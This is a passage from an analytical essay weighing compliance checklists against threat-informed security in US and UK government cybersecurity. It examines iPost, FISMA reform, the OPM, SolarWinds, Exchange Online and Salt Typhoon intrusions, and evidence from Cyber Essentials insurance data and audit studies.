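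State's response to the audit reopened the argument about paperwork. GAO made seven recommendations, and State rejected three. The Center for Regulatory Effectiveness, a group that monitors federal regulation, noted that two of these concerned documents. GAO wanted State to enter iPost's results in its formal security papers and to document its checks on the data. State also saw no need to name the individuals responsible for each site. Nextgov's *GAO raps State's computer security monitoring program* (2011) quotes State's chief financial officer, who called it "impossible and impracticable" to secure every area.

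The State Department had a reasonable case for starting with the data it could collect. But GAO found no documented tests confirming that the scoring software followed the department's stated rules, even though managers were using the results to grade embassies. Measurements can replace written reports only if someone checks that the measurements are right, and those checks usually produce some paperwork too.

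iPost did not solve State's wider security problems. In a later review, GAO found that the department's systems "remain vulnerable", and attributed many of the deficiencies to the way State organised its technology and to an insulated culture. GAO's recent letter to State's chief information officer counts GAO's open recommendations at 95, of which 71 are sensitive, although it credits the department with addressing hundreds of others over the past year.

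### From State to the rest of the government

iPost quickly influenced federal policy. DHS based part of its 2010 design for scoring risk across agencies on State's work. Its continuous monitoring programme, still incomplete at some agencies, then made measurement possible on a much larger scale by offering tools to find devices and check them for weaknesses.

Carper sponsored the 2014 rewrite of FISMA, which confirmed that DHS could issue binding directives to civilian agencies and required OMB to remove wasteful reporting from its rules. OMB also let agencies with adequate monitoring review a system's risk continuously instead of reauthorizing the system every three years. An official still had to accept the risk in writing. GAO had insisted on this in its iPost review, because a person, not a scanner, must take responsibility for leaving a weakness in place.

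OMB's zero-trust memorandum, M-22-09, followed in January 2022. Zero trust means a network does not trust a user or device just because it is already inside. The memorandum gave agencies until the end of fiscal 2024 to meet specific goals, including login methods that resist fake login pages. It also required them to have outside specialists test their applications. Much of this was another list of requirements, but OMB had chosen them with real intrusions in mind, and expert testing can find faults that a document review would miss.

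The Pentagon changed its inspections more directly. In March 2024 it introduced Cyber Operational Readiness Assessments, replacing a programme that had graded units largely on compliance. The assessments give priority to the weaknesses that attackers are most likely to exploit and use ATT&CK to identify them. In September 2025 the Pentagon announced a new Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which is meant to replace static checklists with automation and continuous monitoring from a system's design onwards. So far, the construct is better evidence of the Pentagon leadership's aims than of its units' practice.

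FedRAMP 20x, which the cloud programme launched in 2025, goes furthest towards replacing documents. Cloud providers show that they meet a set of security indicators, as far as possible with evidence that software can check, instead of describing every control at length. Fed Gov Today's *Federal Cybersecurity Must Move Beyond Managing Security by PDF* reports that Branko Boken, a senior CISA engineer, argued for this kind of change. He said that the government had made security "extremely difficult and extremely expensive", which kept small companies out of the federal market without always making systems safer. He spoke at an event sponsored by Carahsoft, which sells technology to the government, but his account closely matches Streufert's 2009 complaint.

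In June 2026 CISA issued BOD 26-04, which sets deadlines for software updates according to risk. The directive could correct one of iPost's faults if agencies judge risk by how attackers use a software flaw and what they could reach through it. But it is still a requirement with a deadline, like the cloud directive that most agencies failed to meet on time.

Meanwhile, the government has been extending documentation requirements to its contractors. In January 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, published a guide for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. *Surprise! GSA Releases New Cybersecurity Requirements* (Wolff, 2026), a law firm's summary, describes five phases: prepare, document, assess, authorize and monitor. A contractor must submit a security and privacy plan, privacy assessments, an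 architecture checklist and a supply-chain plan, and GSA must approve them before an independent assessor examines the system.

Some of the guide's demands are practical. GSA will not approve a system until the contractor has fully implemented nine "showstopper" controls, which include multifactor login, encryption and the repair of flaws. Contractors must also send GSA scan results every quarter, report a suspected incident within an hour, and update their security plan and privacy assessments every year. GSA recommends an annual penetration test but does not require it, so a contractor could meet the guide's terms for years without one.

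The reforms more often added measurements to the existing paperwork than eliminated any of it. Agencies can now learn about a missing update in days instead of waiting for the next certification, and FedRAMP 20x may spare cloud providers some of the writing. But most of the new measures, like iPost's, track whether known weaknesses are present. Davis's proposal to time how long an intruder goes unnoticed would come closer to measuring how an agency fares against a state attacker, but an agency can measure that time only in a real intrusion or a realistic simulation.

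## What investigations of state intrusions say about compliance

After a serious breach, investigators can sometimes work out how the intruders got in, how long they stayed, and whether the victim had neglected a control that would have stopped them. Audits seldom provide this information. Four intrusions have fairly detailed public records, and governments or investigators have blamed foreign states for all four.

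The House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) reports that attackers took the personnel records of 4.2 million current and former federal employees and background-check data on 21.5 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency. GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022) covers the campaign in which Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service reached federal agencies through SolarWinds software. In 2023, a group with ties to the Chinese government, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, read senior American officials' email in Microsoft's Exchange Online service. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts, investigated and published its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). In *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise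 of Networks Worldwide* (2025), a joint advisory led by the US National Security Agency, agencies from thirteen countries describe intrusions that partly overlap with those of Salt Typhoon, the usual name for Chinese state-sponsored hackers who broke into telecommunications networks around the world.

| Case | Compliance status | Way in | Required control missing? | Who detected it | Time to detection |
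|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPM | 11 of 47 systems had no valid authorization | A contractor's stolen login, in one intrusion | Yes, card login for applications | Competing claims about the 2015 discovery | About 20 months for the first intrusion |
| SolarWinds | Agencies with good and bad FISMA ratings | Malicious code in a genuine update | None that would clearly have blocked the update | FireEye, a security company that was also a victim | Nearly two years after the breach of SolarWinds |
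| Exchange Online | Microsoft's government cloud was authorized | Login tokens forged with a stolen key | Rules did not consistently require the relevant controls | The State Department | Two days at State, about a month overall |
| Salt Typhoon | Private companies under many countries' rules | Known flaws in routers and firewalls | Updates that NIST's baselines would require | Government and industry investigators | Unknown; active since at least 2021 |

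### Missing basics

OPM's auditors had documented its failure to follow the rules before anyone discovered the 2015 breaches. Michael Esser, who ran audits for OPM's inspector general, summarised their findings for Congress in *Statement of Michael R. Esser* (2015). His office had reported serious weaknesses in OPM's security management since fiscal 2007. In fiscal 2014, 11 of the agency's 47 systems were running without a valid authorization to operate. Two were support systems that hosted more than 65 per cent of the systems OPM ran itself, and another two belonged to the office responsible for background investigations. The auditors recommended that OPM's director consider shutting down the unauthorized systems, but OPM shut none down.

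An investigator cannot tell from a missing authorization how anyone broke in. OPM's inspector general later made this point in an audit quoted in GovConWire's *2 Years After Massive Data Breach, OPM Still Has IT Vulnerabilities* (2017). A system without an authorization is not necessarily insecure, but it is much more likely to have undiscovered weaknesses.

OPM's technical gaps matter more. OMB had told agencies to require identity cards to log in to all their systems by the start of fiscal 2012. By the end of fiscal 2014, more than 95 per cent of OPM's workstations required a card to reach the network, but none of its 47 major applications required one. OPM also had no accurate list of its servers and databases. Some vulnerability scans failed because the tools lacked the right credentials, and OPM did not scan some servers at all.

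The missing card requirement can be linked to the theft. OPM's director, Katherine Archuleta, told Congress in June 2015 that the intruders had used a stolen login from KeyPoint, a contractor that did background checks. If the applications had required a card, the stolen password would not have been enough to open them, though a skilled intruder who already controlled other parts of the network might still have found another way to the files.

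FedSmith's *New Report Details the Extent of Damage Done by OPM Data Breaches* (2016) quotes the committee's similarly cautious conclusion that OPM could have delayed or limited the theft, and potentially prevented it, with "basic, required security controls" and faster use of newer security tools. Republican staff wrote the committee's report about an agency in a Democratic administration, which gave them a reason to be harsh. But the auditors had published their warnings before the breaches became public, so the main criticisms did not depend on hindsight.

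The committee dated the intruders' first access to July 2012, according to Identity Week's *OPM slammed in congressional report on biometric leak*, but investigators did not identify the first breach until March 2014. They identified more in April 2015. The committee thought that Axiom was probably responsible for the earlier breach and Deep Panda for the later ones, Federal News Network reports. Security companies have linked both groups to China.

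After the breaches, OPM suspended its authorization work while it modernized its computers, and the number of major systems without a valid authorization rose to as many as 23. It later rushed through the backlog in what it called a sprint. The inspector general found that the assessors did not have enough accurate information to judge the systems' risks. The new authorizations therefore gave OPM's officials little reason for confidence.

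Salt Typhoon's victims also left known gaps open. The NSA and its partners wrote that the intruders were having "considerable success" with publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses. Investigators had not seen them use a zero-day. The flaws were in equipment that connects a company's network to the outside world, such as Cisco routers and Palo Alto Networks firewalls, and one had been public since 2018. Every control baseline requires this kind of basic maintenance, but it is easy to neglect. The State Department's iPost scores, for example, had left out routers.

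The same advisory gives two reasons not to conclude that updates would have kept the group out. First, the agencies still considered the group's ways of getting in a "critical information gap" and asked victims for more details. Some of the unexplained entries may have involved flaws that nobody else knew about. Second, the intruders moved between companies through trusted network connections, so a telecom company could install every update and still let them in through a partner that had not.

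Updates also do little to remove intruders who are already inside a network. The group changed router rules to admit traffic from its own addresses, opened remote access on unusual ports and built hidden tunnels for stolen data. Fixing the original flaw afterwards would have left these changes in place. The agencies therefore published the group's habits, including the names it tended to give its access rules and the patterns in its port numbers, so that defenders could search for them.

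The OPM breach and the Salt Typhoon intrusions are the best evidence for baseline security controls. In both cases, foreign states got into important networks through gaps that an ordinary checklist would have covered. But neither case shows what those states would have done if the gaps had been closed, and an intelligence service that wants the background files of people with security clearances is unlikely to give up after one failed attempt.

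### Basics that would not have helped

Installing updates promptly did not protect agencies against the SolarWinds campaign, because the malicious code arrived in an official update from the supplier. An agency that installed the update quickly was exposed sooner than one that fell behind. A monitoring tool that penalised computers for missing updates would have encouraged staff to install the malicious one.

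The attack began at the supplier, SolarWinds, whose chief executive dated the breach of its network to as early as January 2019, according to GAO. NIST's catalogue includes controls for supply-chain risk, but an agency's assessors can rarely inspect the network on which a supplier builds its software. Agencies could have limited the damage by letting their SolarWinds servers communicate only with a few approved addresses, which would have made it much harder for the malicious code to contact its operators for instructions. That is a reason to plan for a compromised supplier. Installing updates and using strong passwords would not have restricted the code in this way.

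FireEye, a security company, discovered the campaign in December 2020 while investigating a break-in at its own network. By then the Russian service had gained access to nine federal agencies, according to House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Chairwoman Maloney Issues Statement on GAO Audit of Federal Agency Response* (2022). Those agencies had security programmes and annual evaluations, and some had good ratings, but none found the intruders before FireEye did.

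The Exchange Online intruders could open their victims' mailboxes without entering the victims' networks. When someone logs in to a cloud service, the provider issues a token, a piece of data that proves the person has logged in. The provider signs the token with a secret key, and the mail service checks the signature before it opens the mailbox. Anyone who steals the key can sign new tokens and open mailboxes without a password or multifactor login, because the forged token indicates that the login has already happened.

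Storm-0558 had a key that Microsoft created in 2016. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but delayed. Microsoft was replacing such keys by hand, and stopped in 2021 after a major outage linked to the process. It had no automatic alert to warn staff that an active key was getting old. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail, but a flaw in how Microsoft's software checked tokens let it open business and government mailboxes too. Together, the two mistakes gave the intruders access to almost any Exchange Online account in the world. They used this access against 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts.

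The State and Commerce Departments could have met every requirement for their own computers and still not have prevented the Exchange Online intrusion. Microsoft could have prevented it, and the Cyber Safety Review Board called it preventable. But Microsoft's government cloud had been through the FedRAMP and Defense Department authorization processes, and the Board found that federal compliance requirements did not consistently include sound management of keys or tokens. Of the four cases, this one best supports critics of compliance, because an authorized provider made a dangerous mistake that the rules did not reliably cover.

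Other cloud companies had built better defences after studying similar attacks. In 2009 hackers broke into Google and more than twenty other companies in a campaign called Operation Aurora. Google later linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the group behind Aurora. After Aurora, Google rebuilt its login system to record each token it issues, wherever possible, and check that record when someone presents the token. A forged token has no record, so it fails the check even if its signature is valid. Amazon gave each customer's users their own keys and limited each signed request to one specific action, which would make a single stolen key much less useful.

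The Board listed these practices with several others, including frequent automatic replacement of keys, and judged that each would have helped to prevent, limit or detect the intrusion. This is good evidence for choosing defences by studying attackers, but weaker evidence about how the other companies would have fared, because the Board learned about their defences mainly by talking to them, and nobody knows whether Storm-0558 tried to break into them in 2023. Microsoft also knew about Operation Aurora, so knowing about an attacker evidently does not help much if a company doesn't act on it.

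The Board wanted NIST to add its technical recommendations to the control catalogue, and FedRAMP to identify further requirements for the most important parts of cloud services. Those changes would require companies that had ignored Aurora to catch up, but only after an attacker had used the method successfully.

Nobody has established how Storm-0558 obtained the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including a dishonest insider and a quantum computer. In September 2023 it said that the intruders had probably found the key in a file saved during a system crash. It soon realised that it had no evidence of the key in any such file, but did not correct the statement publicly until March 2024. Microsoft believes that the theft was connected to an intrusion in 2021, when Storm-0558 used the compromised laptop of an engineer from a company Microsoft had bought. Microsoft lacked the logs to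 prove this.

Short log retention also made it uncertain when the intruders first accessed mailboxes. Microsoft dated the first access to 15 May 2023 from logs that it kept for only thirty days, but the Board heard that access might have begun earlier. The Board recommended that cloud providers keep logs about a signing key for as long as the key is in use and at least two years afterwards.

When Microsoft disabled the stolen key in late June, Storm-0558 almost immediately tried to get back into the same mailboxes with phishing emails, a much less sophisticated method. Ordinary defences such as multifactor login, which had been irrelevant a week earlier, were then useful.

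### The alert called Big Yellow Taxi

The State Department detected the Exchange Online intrusion because its security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches its systems and responds to alerts, had written its own rules to detect unusual mailbox access. One rule, which staff called Big Yellow Taxi, used a Microsoft log that records each time a person or program opens items in a mailbox. Analysts had listed the applications that normally read State's email and how they behaved, and the rules raised an alert when access departed from that pattern.

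The State Department first noticed odd activity on 15 June 2023, and the next day it received several alerts from a detection rule called Big Yellow Taxi. These could easily have been false alarms, which the rule had produced before, but staff investigated, called Microsoft that Friday and worked through a holiday weekend. By Monday they knew that an intruder had opened six accounts, including those of people preparing the Secretary of State's trip to Beijing.

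The analysts had not predicted a stolen signing key, but they had spent three years dealing with unusual access to mailboxes. They looked for signs of mail being read, which the intruders had to do however they got in. CISA later recreated most of the attack and concluded that the intruders could not have avoided leaving traces in that log. A defence based on what attackers must do once inside can therefore detect an attack that uses a method nobody has seen before, provided someone responds to the alert.

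A comparison with the Commerce Department gives some idea of how much this helped. State later told the FBI that the intruders had been in its mailboxes since 13 June, two days before its staff noticed. The intruders had access to Commerce's data by 6 June, and Commerce learned of it when Microsoft called on 23 June. Two departments are too few for a reliable estimate, and State's quick response still came too late to prevent the theft of about 60,000 emails. But the same attacker used the same key against both departments, which makes the comparison fairer than most.

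State also had an advantage because it had paid for a premium licence. Microsoft supplied the mailbox log only to customers with that licence, and few if any of the other victims had it. Microsoft could turn on the extra logging for Commerce after the intrusion, but could not recover records it had never collected. The Board recommended that cloud companies provide such logs free of charge and keep them for at least six months, and that FedRAMP strengthen its minimum logging requirements. Those are compliance measures, and without them many organisations could not write an alert like State's. The log alone would not have been enough, though. The Board heard that few organisations analysed it in detail, and smaller ones would struggle to do so.

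### American escorts for engineers in China

A company can also formally meet a security requirement and still leave a foreign state a way to gain access. The Pentagon requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents. Microsoft maintained its cloud services with a worldwide workforce, including engineers in China. About a decade ago, it began using "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who acted as intermediaries between the foreign engineers and the Pentagon's systems.

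An engineer might explain that a firewall needed updating and supply the commands, which the escort would copy and paste into the Pentagon's cloud. The escort met the citizenship requirement even though an engineer in China chose the commands. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, found that escorts did not necessarily have the technical skill to spot a problem. Experts told ProPublica that Chinese citizens and companies would find it hard to refuse a direct request from China's security services.

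Microsoft mentioned the escorts about two-thirds of the way through the 125-page security plan it gave the Pentagon in February 2025. It said that a screened operator would escort any unscreened staff who needed access, but not that some of those staff were foreigners working in China. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's technology, reviewed the plan and accepted it. John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the department, had never heard of the practice and blamed it partly on officials' failure to ask "the perfect question".

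An outside assessor did not alert them either. Microsoft hired and paid Kratos to do its annual assessments, as the rules allow. Microsoft said it had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos but not directly to federal officials. Kratos said its job was to check whether a provider had documented its controls accurately, but did not say whether Microsoft had done so in this plan. It strongly denied a former Microsoft employee's claim that Microsoft was paying for the result it wanted.

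Microsoft said that it had disclosed the arrangement, that the government had approved it, and that it monitored the sessions closely and had other layers of protection. ProPublica's account is evidence of exposure, but it does not establish that China used the escorts to steal anything, so this case differs in kind from the four intrusions. One could also argue that the arrangement did not satisfy the citizenship rule, since the rule was presumably meant to keep foreigners from controlling what happened to the data. But the Pentagon's reviewers accepted the arrangement, and in practice an arrangement usually counts as compliant if reviewers accept it.

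A threat-informed review would have started by asking whom the Chinese intelligence services could pressure to change the Pentagon's systems. Reviewers who knew where the engineers were would have identified them fairly quickly. If Microsoft had left the engineers' location out of its answers to this review too, the reviewers might also have missed them.

Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for this work in July 2025. Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025) reports that the Pentagon then barred cloud vendors from using staff in China on its systems and required them to keep records of maintenance by their other foreign engineers. The ban closes the route that reporters found. The Pentagon had earlier left open the possibility of letting escorted engineers from other foreign countries view its systems but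 not change them, so it still has to judge which of them a hostile intelligence service might recruit.

### The attacks that nobody investigates

All these investigations followed successful intrusions. Congress does not commission long reports on a foreign intelligence service's failed attempts to break into an agency. This selection problem makes it hard to tell from breach reports how much any control helps.

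Investigators who see only successful breaches cannot tell whether keeping up with updates protects organisations, because they don't know how many of the organisations attacked had neglected their updates. Suppose a foreign service attacks 100 organisations and breaks into 50, of which 40 had neglected their updates. If 50 of the 100 had neglected them, the service broke into 40 of those 50 but only 10 of the 50 that had kept up, so updates provided good protection. If 80 had neglected them, the service broke into 40 of those 80 and 10 of the other 20, which is half of each group, so updates made no difference.

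The second situation is plausible. GAO's 2005 audit found weak access controls at nearly all the major agencies, so an investigator at almost any of them would have found a missing basic control to blame after a breach. The case against compliance has the same problem. The SolarWinds and Exchange Online intrusions became famous partly because the intruders breached so many well-protected organisations, while a basic control that stops a state's first attempt is rarely reported.

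Even a thorough investigation may have incomplete evidence. OPM gave the House Oversight Committee visitor logs that were almost entirely redacted. It also erased all the data on a device before returning it to CyTech, a company that claimed its product had discovered the 2015 breach. Congress was investigating at the time and had ordered OPM to preserve its records.

Comparing organisations that faced the same attack, such as State and Commerce, reduces the selection problem, but the attacker's choices can still distort the comparison. Most customers that received the malicious SolarWinds update escaped a deeper intrusion, but this is not evidence that their defences worked, because the Russian service pursued only the targets it considered valuable. Storm-0558 could have opened far more mailboxes than it did, and Microsoft thought it held back partly to avoid detection.

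Records of failed attempts would be more useful, and the Exchange Online investigation contains a few. After Microsoft disabled the stolen key, it saw the intruders try to forge new tokens and fail. Microsoft could see those attempts because by then it knew which key to look for. Most organisations that repel a foreign service probably never learn who tried to get in.

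## Whether control baselines reduce breaches

The main argument for using control baselines against state attackers is that states usually break in by ordinary means. It comes from *Disrupting Nation State Hackers* (Joyce, 2016), a conference talk in which Rob Joyce, then head of the NSA's hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, explained how to make such break-ins harder.

Joyce said it was "not that common" for states to run their operations on zero-days, though many people thought they did. On big corporate networks, he said, "persistence and focus will get you in without a zero day", because other routes were easier, less risky and more productive (The Register, 2016). One of those routes was a publicly known flaw that a company had not fixed, so he urged companies to install updates automatically. *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2016) reports that Joyce also thought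 stealing logins was more fruitful than using zero-days.

If Joyce was right, a baseline removes the routes that a state would normally try first. Salt Typhoon succeeded by exploiting old router flaws, which fits this account.

Joyce had a reason to play down zero-days, since critics were accusing the NSA of keeping software flaws secret instead of having them fixed. Schneier cited the talk in an essay making this complaint. The talk is also ten years old, and the argument holds only while zero-days are more trouble than the alternatives.

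A bigger difficulty is that a state's usual methods are a poor guide to what it would do if they stopped working. Fortune (2016) reports Joyce's claim that his unit succeeded by knowing a network better than the people who set it up. In IBTimes UK's account, he said attackers would "look and look and look for that esoteric kind of edge case". An organisation might close 99 easy routes and still be breached by a team that has a year to find another. Joyce evidently did not expect the basics to be enough, because he also told his audience to consider that an intruder might already be inside.

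### Lists drawn up from attacks

Baselines can be threat-informed if their authors choose the controls by studying intrusions. The British government did this for Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme it launched in 2014. *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, by Anne W, who runs industry assurance at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes the scheme's origin. The NCSC's forerunner had investigated attacks on several large organisations. Its investigators judged that each attack came from a capable actor using techniques that were not cutting-edge. One or more of five controls would have stopped the attacks from progressing.

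Those controls became the scheme:

- firewalls that block unnecessary connections from the internet
- secure configuration, which includes turning off services that a computer does not need
- user accounts that give people access only to what their work requires
- protection against malicious software
- prompt installation of security updates

The Critical Security Controls, the short American list that Alan Paller promoted, have a similar origin. The drafters included people from the NSA and other agencies who knew how real intrusions worked, and they prioritized safeguards against the methods attackers used.

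A list like this lets organisations benefit from intelligence they could not gather themselves. But it is based only on attacks that somebody has already noticed, and it can go out of date. The basic controls in Cyber Essentials have not changed since 2014. Anne W defends this by arguing that even sophisticated attackers keep exploiting basic weaknesses. As in the OPM and Salt Typhoon cases, the investigators also could not know whether a blocked attacker would have found another route.

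### Accountability, comparison and money

Baselines help companies compare suppliers even where they don't stop nation-state attackers. A company with forty suppliers can ask each for the same certificate. It would learn much less by comparing forty red-team reports, because the testers' skills, goals and time would differ.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which runs Cyber Essentials with the NCSC, commissioned the *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024). The evaluation surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. Of the holders, 61 per cent said they were more likely to choose a certified supplier, and 48 per cent said certification saved them time when they checked a supplier's security.

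The scheme also requires a board member to sign the assessment and the organisation to renew its certificate every year. The board therefore cannot easily deny responsibility for updates if an intruder later gets in through a two-year-old flaw.

Security managers can use the same certificate to get funding. An executive may ignore a warning about foreign spies but will probably pay for updates if the company would otherwise lose a contract. Government contracts were the most common main reason for first getting certified, cited by 35 per cent of holders. Threat-informed testing rarely helps managers get funding in this way unless a customer or regulator demands it. Many small firms also cannot do such testing, while organisations with fewer than fifty staff hold 69 per cent of basic Cyber Essentials certificates.

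These benefits depend on what the certificate covers and how it is checked. The basic level of Cyber Essentials is a self-assessment that a certification body reviews, and only the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent technical tests. A more elaborate certificate does not guarantee that an organisation has the basic controls either. DSIT's researchers found 53 organisations that were certified to ISO 27001, an international standard for managing security, but not to Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42 per cent said they met only some of the five Cyber Essentials controls.

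### Certified firms make fewer insurance claims

The figure British officials quote most often comes from insurance. Certification can include free cyber insurance, and according to Anne W, the insurer's data show that certified organisations are 92 per cent less likely to make a claim than those without a certificate. An earlier figure, based on 2022 claims, was 80 per cent. DSIT explains that the earlier figure compared certified organisations with uncertified ones that held the same insurance policy. That is a fairer comparison than one with all British businesses.

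In February 2026 the UK government's *Businesses urged to “lock the door” on cyber criminals* cited the 92 per cent figure as "proving it works". The figure does not prove that, because organisations choose whether to seek a certificate. Suppose that 1 per cent of careful firms and 10 per cent of careless firms make a claim each year, whether or not they are certified. If every certified firm is careful but only half of uncertified firms are, the claim rate is 1 per cent for certified firms and 5.5 per cent for uncertified firms. Even though certification has prevented no claims, the rate is about 82 per cent lower among certified firms.

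Some evidence suggests that this bias is real. Certificate holders told DSIT's researchers that they would very probably have put the controls in place anyway, and 76 per cent had taken precautions that the scheme did not require. But the many firms that got certified to win a contract may not have been especially careful beforehand. Comparing those firms' claims before and after certification would be a much better test than the comparison that ministers quote.

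DSIT's study relied on measures such as how well protected people felt, rather than a count of prevented attacks, because successful attacks may be rare and organisations may not disclose them. Among certificate holders, 82 per cent were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. But organisations that had never held a certificate were about as confident in their own security, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence.

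The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 organisations held certificates in February 2024, fewer than 1 per cent of those eligible. Because this group is so small and unusual, other firms may not see the same drop in claims.

Still, the five controls probably account for part of a difference as large as 80 or 92 per cent, since each blocks a method that criminals use every day. The insurance data reasonably support the claim that baselines reduce ordinary crime, but they don't show by how much.

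### Which controls go with fewer claims

In *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), the American insurance broker and consultancy Marsh McLennan examined individual controls. Its analysts matched clients' self-assessment questionnaires to US claims from November 2020 to November 2021. They also counted incidents that clients had reported but that had not caused an insured loss.

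For each control, the analysts divided the probability of an incident among organisations without it by the probability among organisations with it. A ratio of 2 means that organisations without the control were twice as likely to have an incident. Some of the highest ratios were these:

| Control | Ratio | Organisations that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that enforce secure settings on computers and reapply them | 5.58 | 96% |
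| Management of administrator rights on individual computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Advanced security software on computers | 2.23 | 82% |
| A SOC with basic monitoring and alerts | 2.19 | 88% |
| A seven-day target for fixing high-severity flaws | 2.19 | 24% |
| A seven-day target for fixing critical flaws | 1.57 | 53% |

The largest ratio, 5.58, is probably the least reliable, because only 4 per cent of organisations lacked tools to enforce secure settings. If 1,000 organisations answered and 2 per cent of those with the tools had an incident, that ratio would mean that about 11 per cent of the 40 without them, or four or five organisations, had one. A couple more or fewer incidents in that group would change the ratio a great deal.

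The analysts considered each control separately, so some of the benefit attributed to a control may come from others that usually accompany it. The results for software flaws suggest this happened. A quick deadline for fixing critical flaws, the most dangerous kind, was associated with a smaller benefit than the same deadline for the less severe "high" category. Fixing high-severity flaws quickly may mainly be a sign of a well-run organisation.

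Organisations that required multifactor login for administrators had a ratio of 0.85, which means they had slightly more incidents than those that did not. Multifactor login probably did not cause the extra incidents. Organisations that required it for remote login, for administrators and for their most sensitive data had a combined ratio of 1.44. Marsh McLennan concluded that multifactor login helps only when an organisation uses it broadly, which makes sense because an intruder can look for an account that lacks it.

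Marsh's later *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) supports the same point. It reports that each additional 25 per cent of computers with endpoint detection and response (software that watches a computer for signs of an attack) was associated with a further 10 per cent drop in the likelihood of a breach. Multifactor login that resists fake login pages was associated with a 9 per cent lower likelihood of a breach than weaker kinds. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) adds that nearly every organisation now has some form of multifactor login, so having it no longer distinguishes the safer ones. An auditor who records only whether a control exists would miss most of these differences.

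Organisations that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were also 13 per cent less likely to have a serious incident, and Help Net Security reports better results among those that ran red-team tests. This is some evidence for threat-informed security, though it has the same weakness as the evidence for baselines. Organisations that can afford a red team can usually afford other defences too, and Marsh thinks planning leads organisations to improve their other controls.

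Two other recent studies add limited evidence. *Prescriptive Zero Trust* (2025) examined eleven groups of technical controls, found that none had an exceedingly strong correlation with preventing breaches, and argued on that basis for using several layers. *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) followed 15 organisations before and after they adopted sets of controls, and found that incidents became less frequent. Poorer detection probably does not explain the fall, because the organisations also recorded much more of what happened on their systems, which would normally reveal more incidents. But a before-and-after comparison cannot by itself rule out other causes, such as criminals turning to other targets.

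### Hospitals that adopt security for show

An organisation can have a control and barely use it. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) studied this problem in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, which covered hospitals with and without data breaches. They distinguished "substantive" from "symbolic" adoption of security practices. Tong explains in *Paper Summary* that a substantive adopter's outward signals accurately represent what it does.

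For example, two hospitals might buy the same system for logging who opens patients' files. At one, a staff member reviews the logs each week and asks nurses why they looked at a celebrity's file. The other bought the system because regulators and neighbouring hospitals expected it, and nobody reads the logs. Both hospitals would pass a check on whether they had the system.

The researchers expected more security technology to reduce breaches directly, but it did not. *Better hospital IT security doesn't mean fewer cyberattacks* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2018) quotes their conclusion that "institutional factors create the conditions under which IT security investments can be more effective". That is, the benefit of security technology depended on the kind of hospital that bought it.

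This supports critics who say that organisations can satisfy a checklist without becoming safer. Defenders of baselines can reply that the same technology appears to work better where people take it seriously. Part of the finding is inferred, however, because the researchers explained symbolic adoption by the characteristics of hospitals and could not observe how staff used each tool. A curious employee may also cause a breach of patient records, so the study is only a rough guide to how a hospital would fare against a foreign intelligence service.

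### Financial audits and hacking

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, requires companies listed on American stock exchanges to report whether their internal controls over financial reporting are effective. Managers assess the controls, and outside auditors review them separately. If audits of controls predict breaches, companies whose controls were judged ineffective should be breached more often.

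*The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (Westland, 2018) compared the reports of 3,398 listed companies from 2005 to 2015 with a public list of 388 breaches, 213 of which had occurred at 184 of the companies. It then tested whether managers' and auditors' verdicts were related to each kind of breach.

For hacking and malicious software, the verdicts and audit fees together explained only 4 or 5 per cent of the variation, and none of the verdicts had a statistically significant effect. Auditors' adverse verdicts were significantly associated with payment card fraud, such as the use of devices that copy cards at shop tills, but only twelve of the 388 breaches were of this kind.

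Westland also wrote that auditors had given adverse verdicts in all the card breaches and about a third of the insider breaches. Those figures match coefficients in his regressions, which do not measure how often auditors gave adverse verdicts. The insider result could easily have arisen by chance, as could his estimate that a negative audit goes with 8.5 per cent more frequent breaches. Two of his tables also give opposite directions for that association. The study therefore offers some support for a link between adverse audits and card fraud, almost none for a link with insider breaches, and none for a link with hacking.

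The study's design also limits what it can show about hacking. The regressions for each kind of breach covered only companies that had suffered a breach, so they cannot show whether companies with good audits suffered fewer. By 2009 auditors were giving adverse verdicts only about 2 per cent of the time, so the verdicts could hardly separate strong companies from weak ones. Most importantly, these auditors check whether a company's accounts are reliable, and a spy who copies the designs for a new engine leaves the accounts unchanged. The study is a good reason not to treat a financial audit as proof of security, but it is only weak evidence against baselines designed to stop intruders.

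### A high success rate can hide failure against states

None of these results separates state attacks from other attacks. If states carry out a small share of attacks, a baseline's overall success rate is almost no evidence of how well it works against them.

Suppose an organisation faces 10,000 attacks, of which 99 per cent are ordinary and 1 per cent come from states. Its baseline stops 95 per cent of the ordinary attacks but only 20 per cent of those from states. It therefore stops 9,405 of the 9,900 ordinary attacks and 20 of the 100 state attacks. The total is 9,425, a success rate of 94.25 per cent. Changing how well the baseline works against states barely affects the result:

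| State attacks stopped | All attacks stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 94.05% |
| 20% | 94.25% |
| All | 95.05% |

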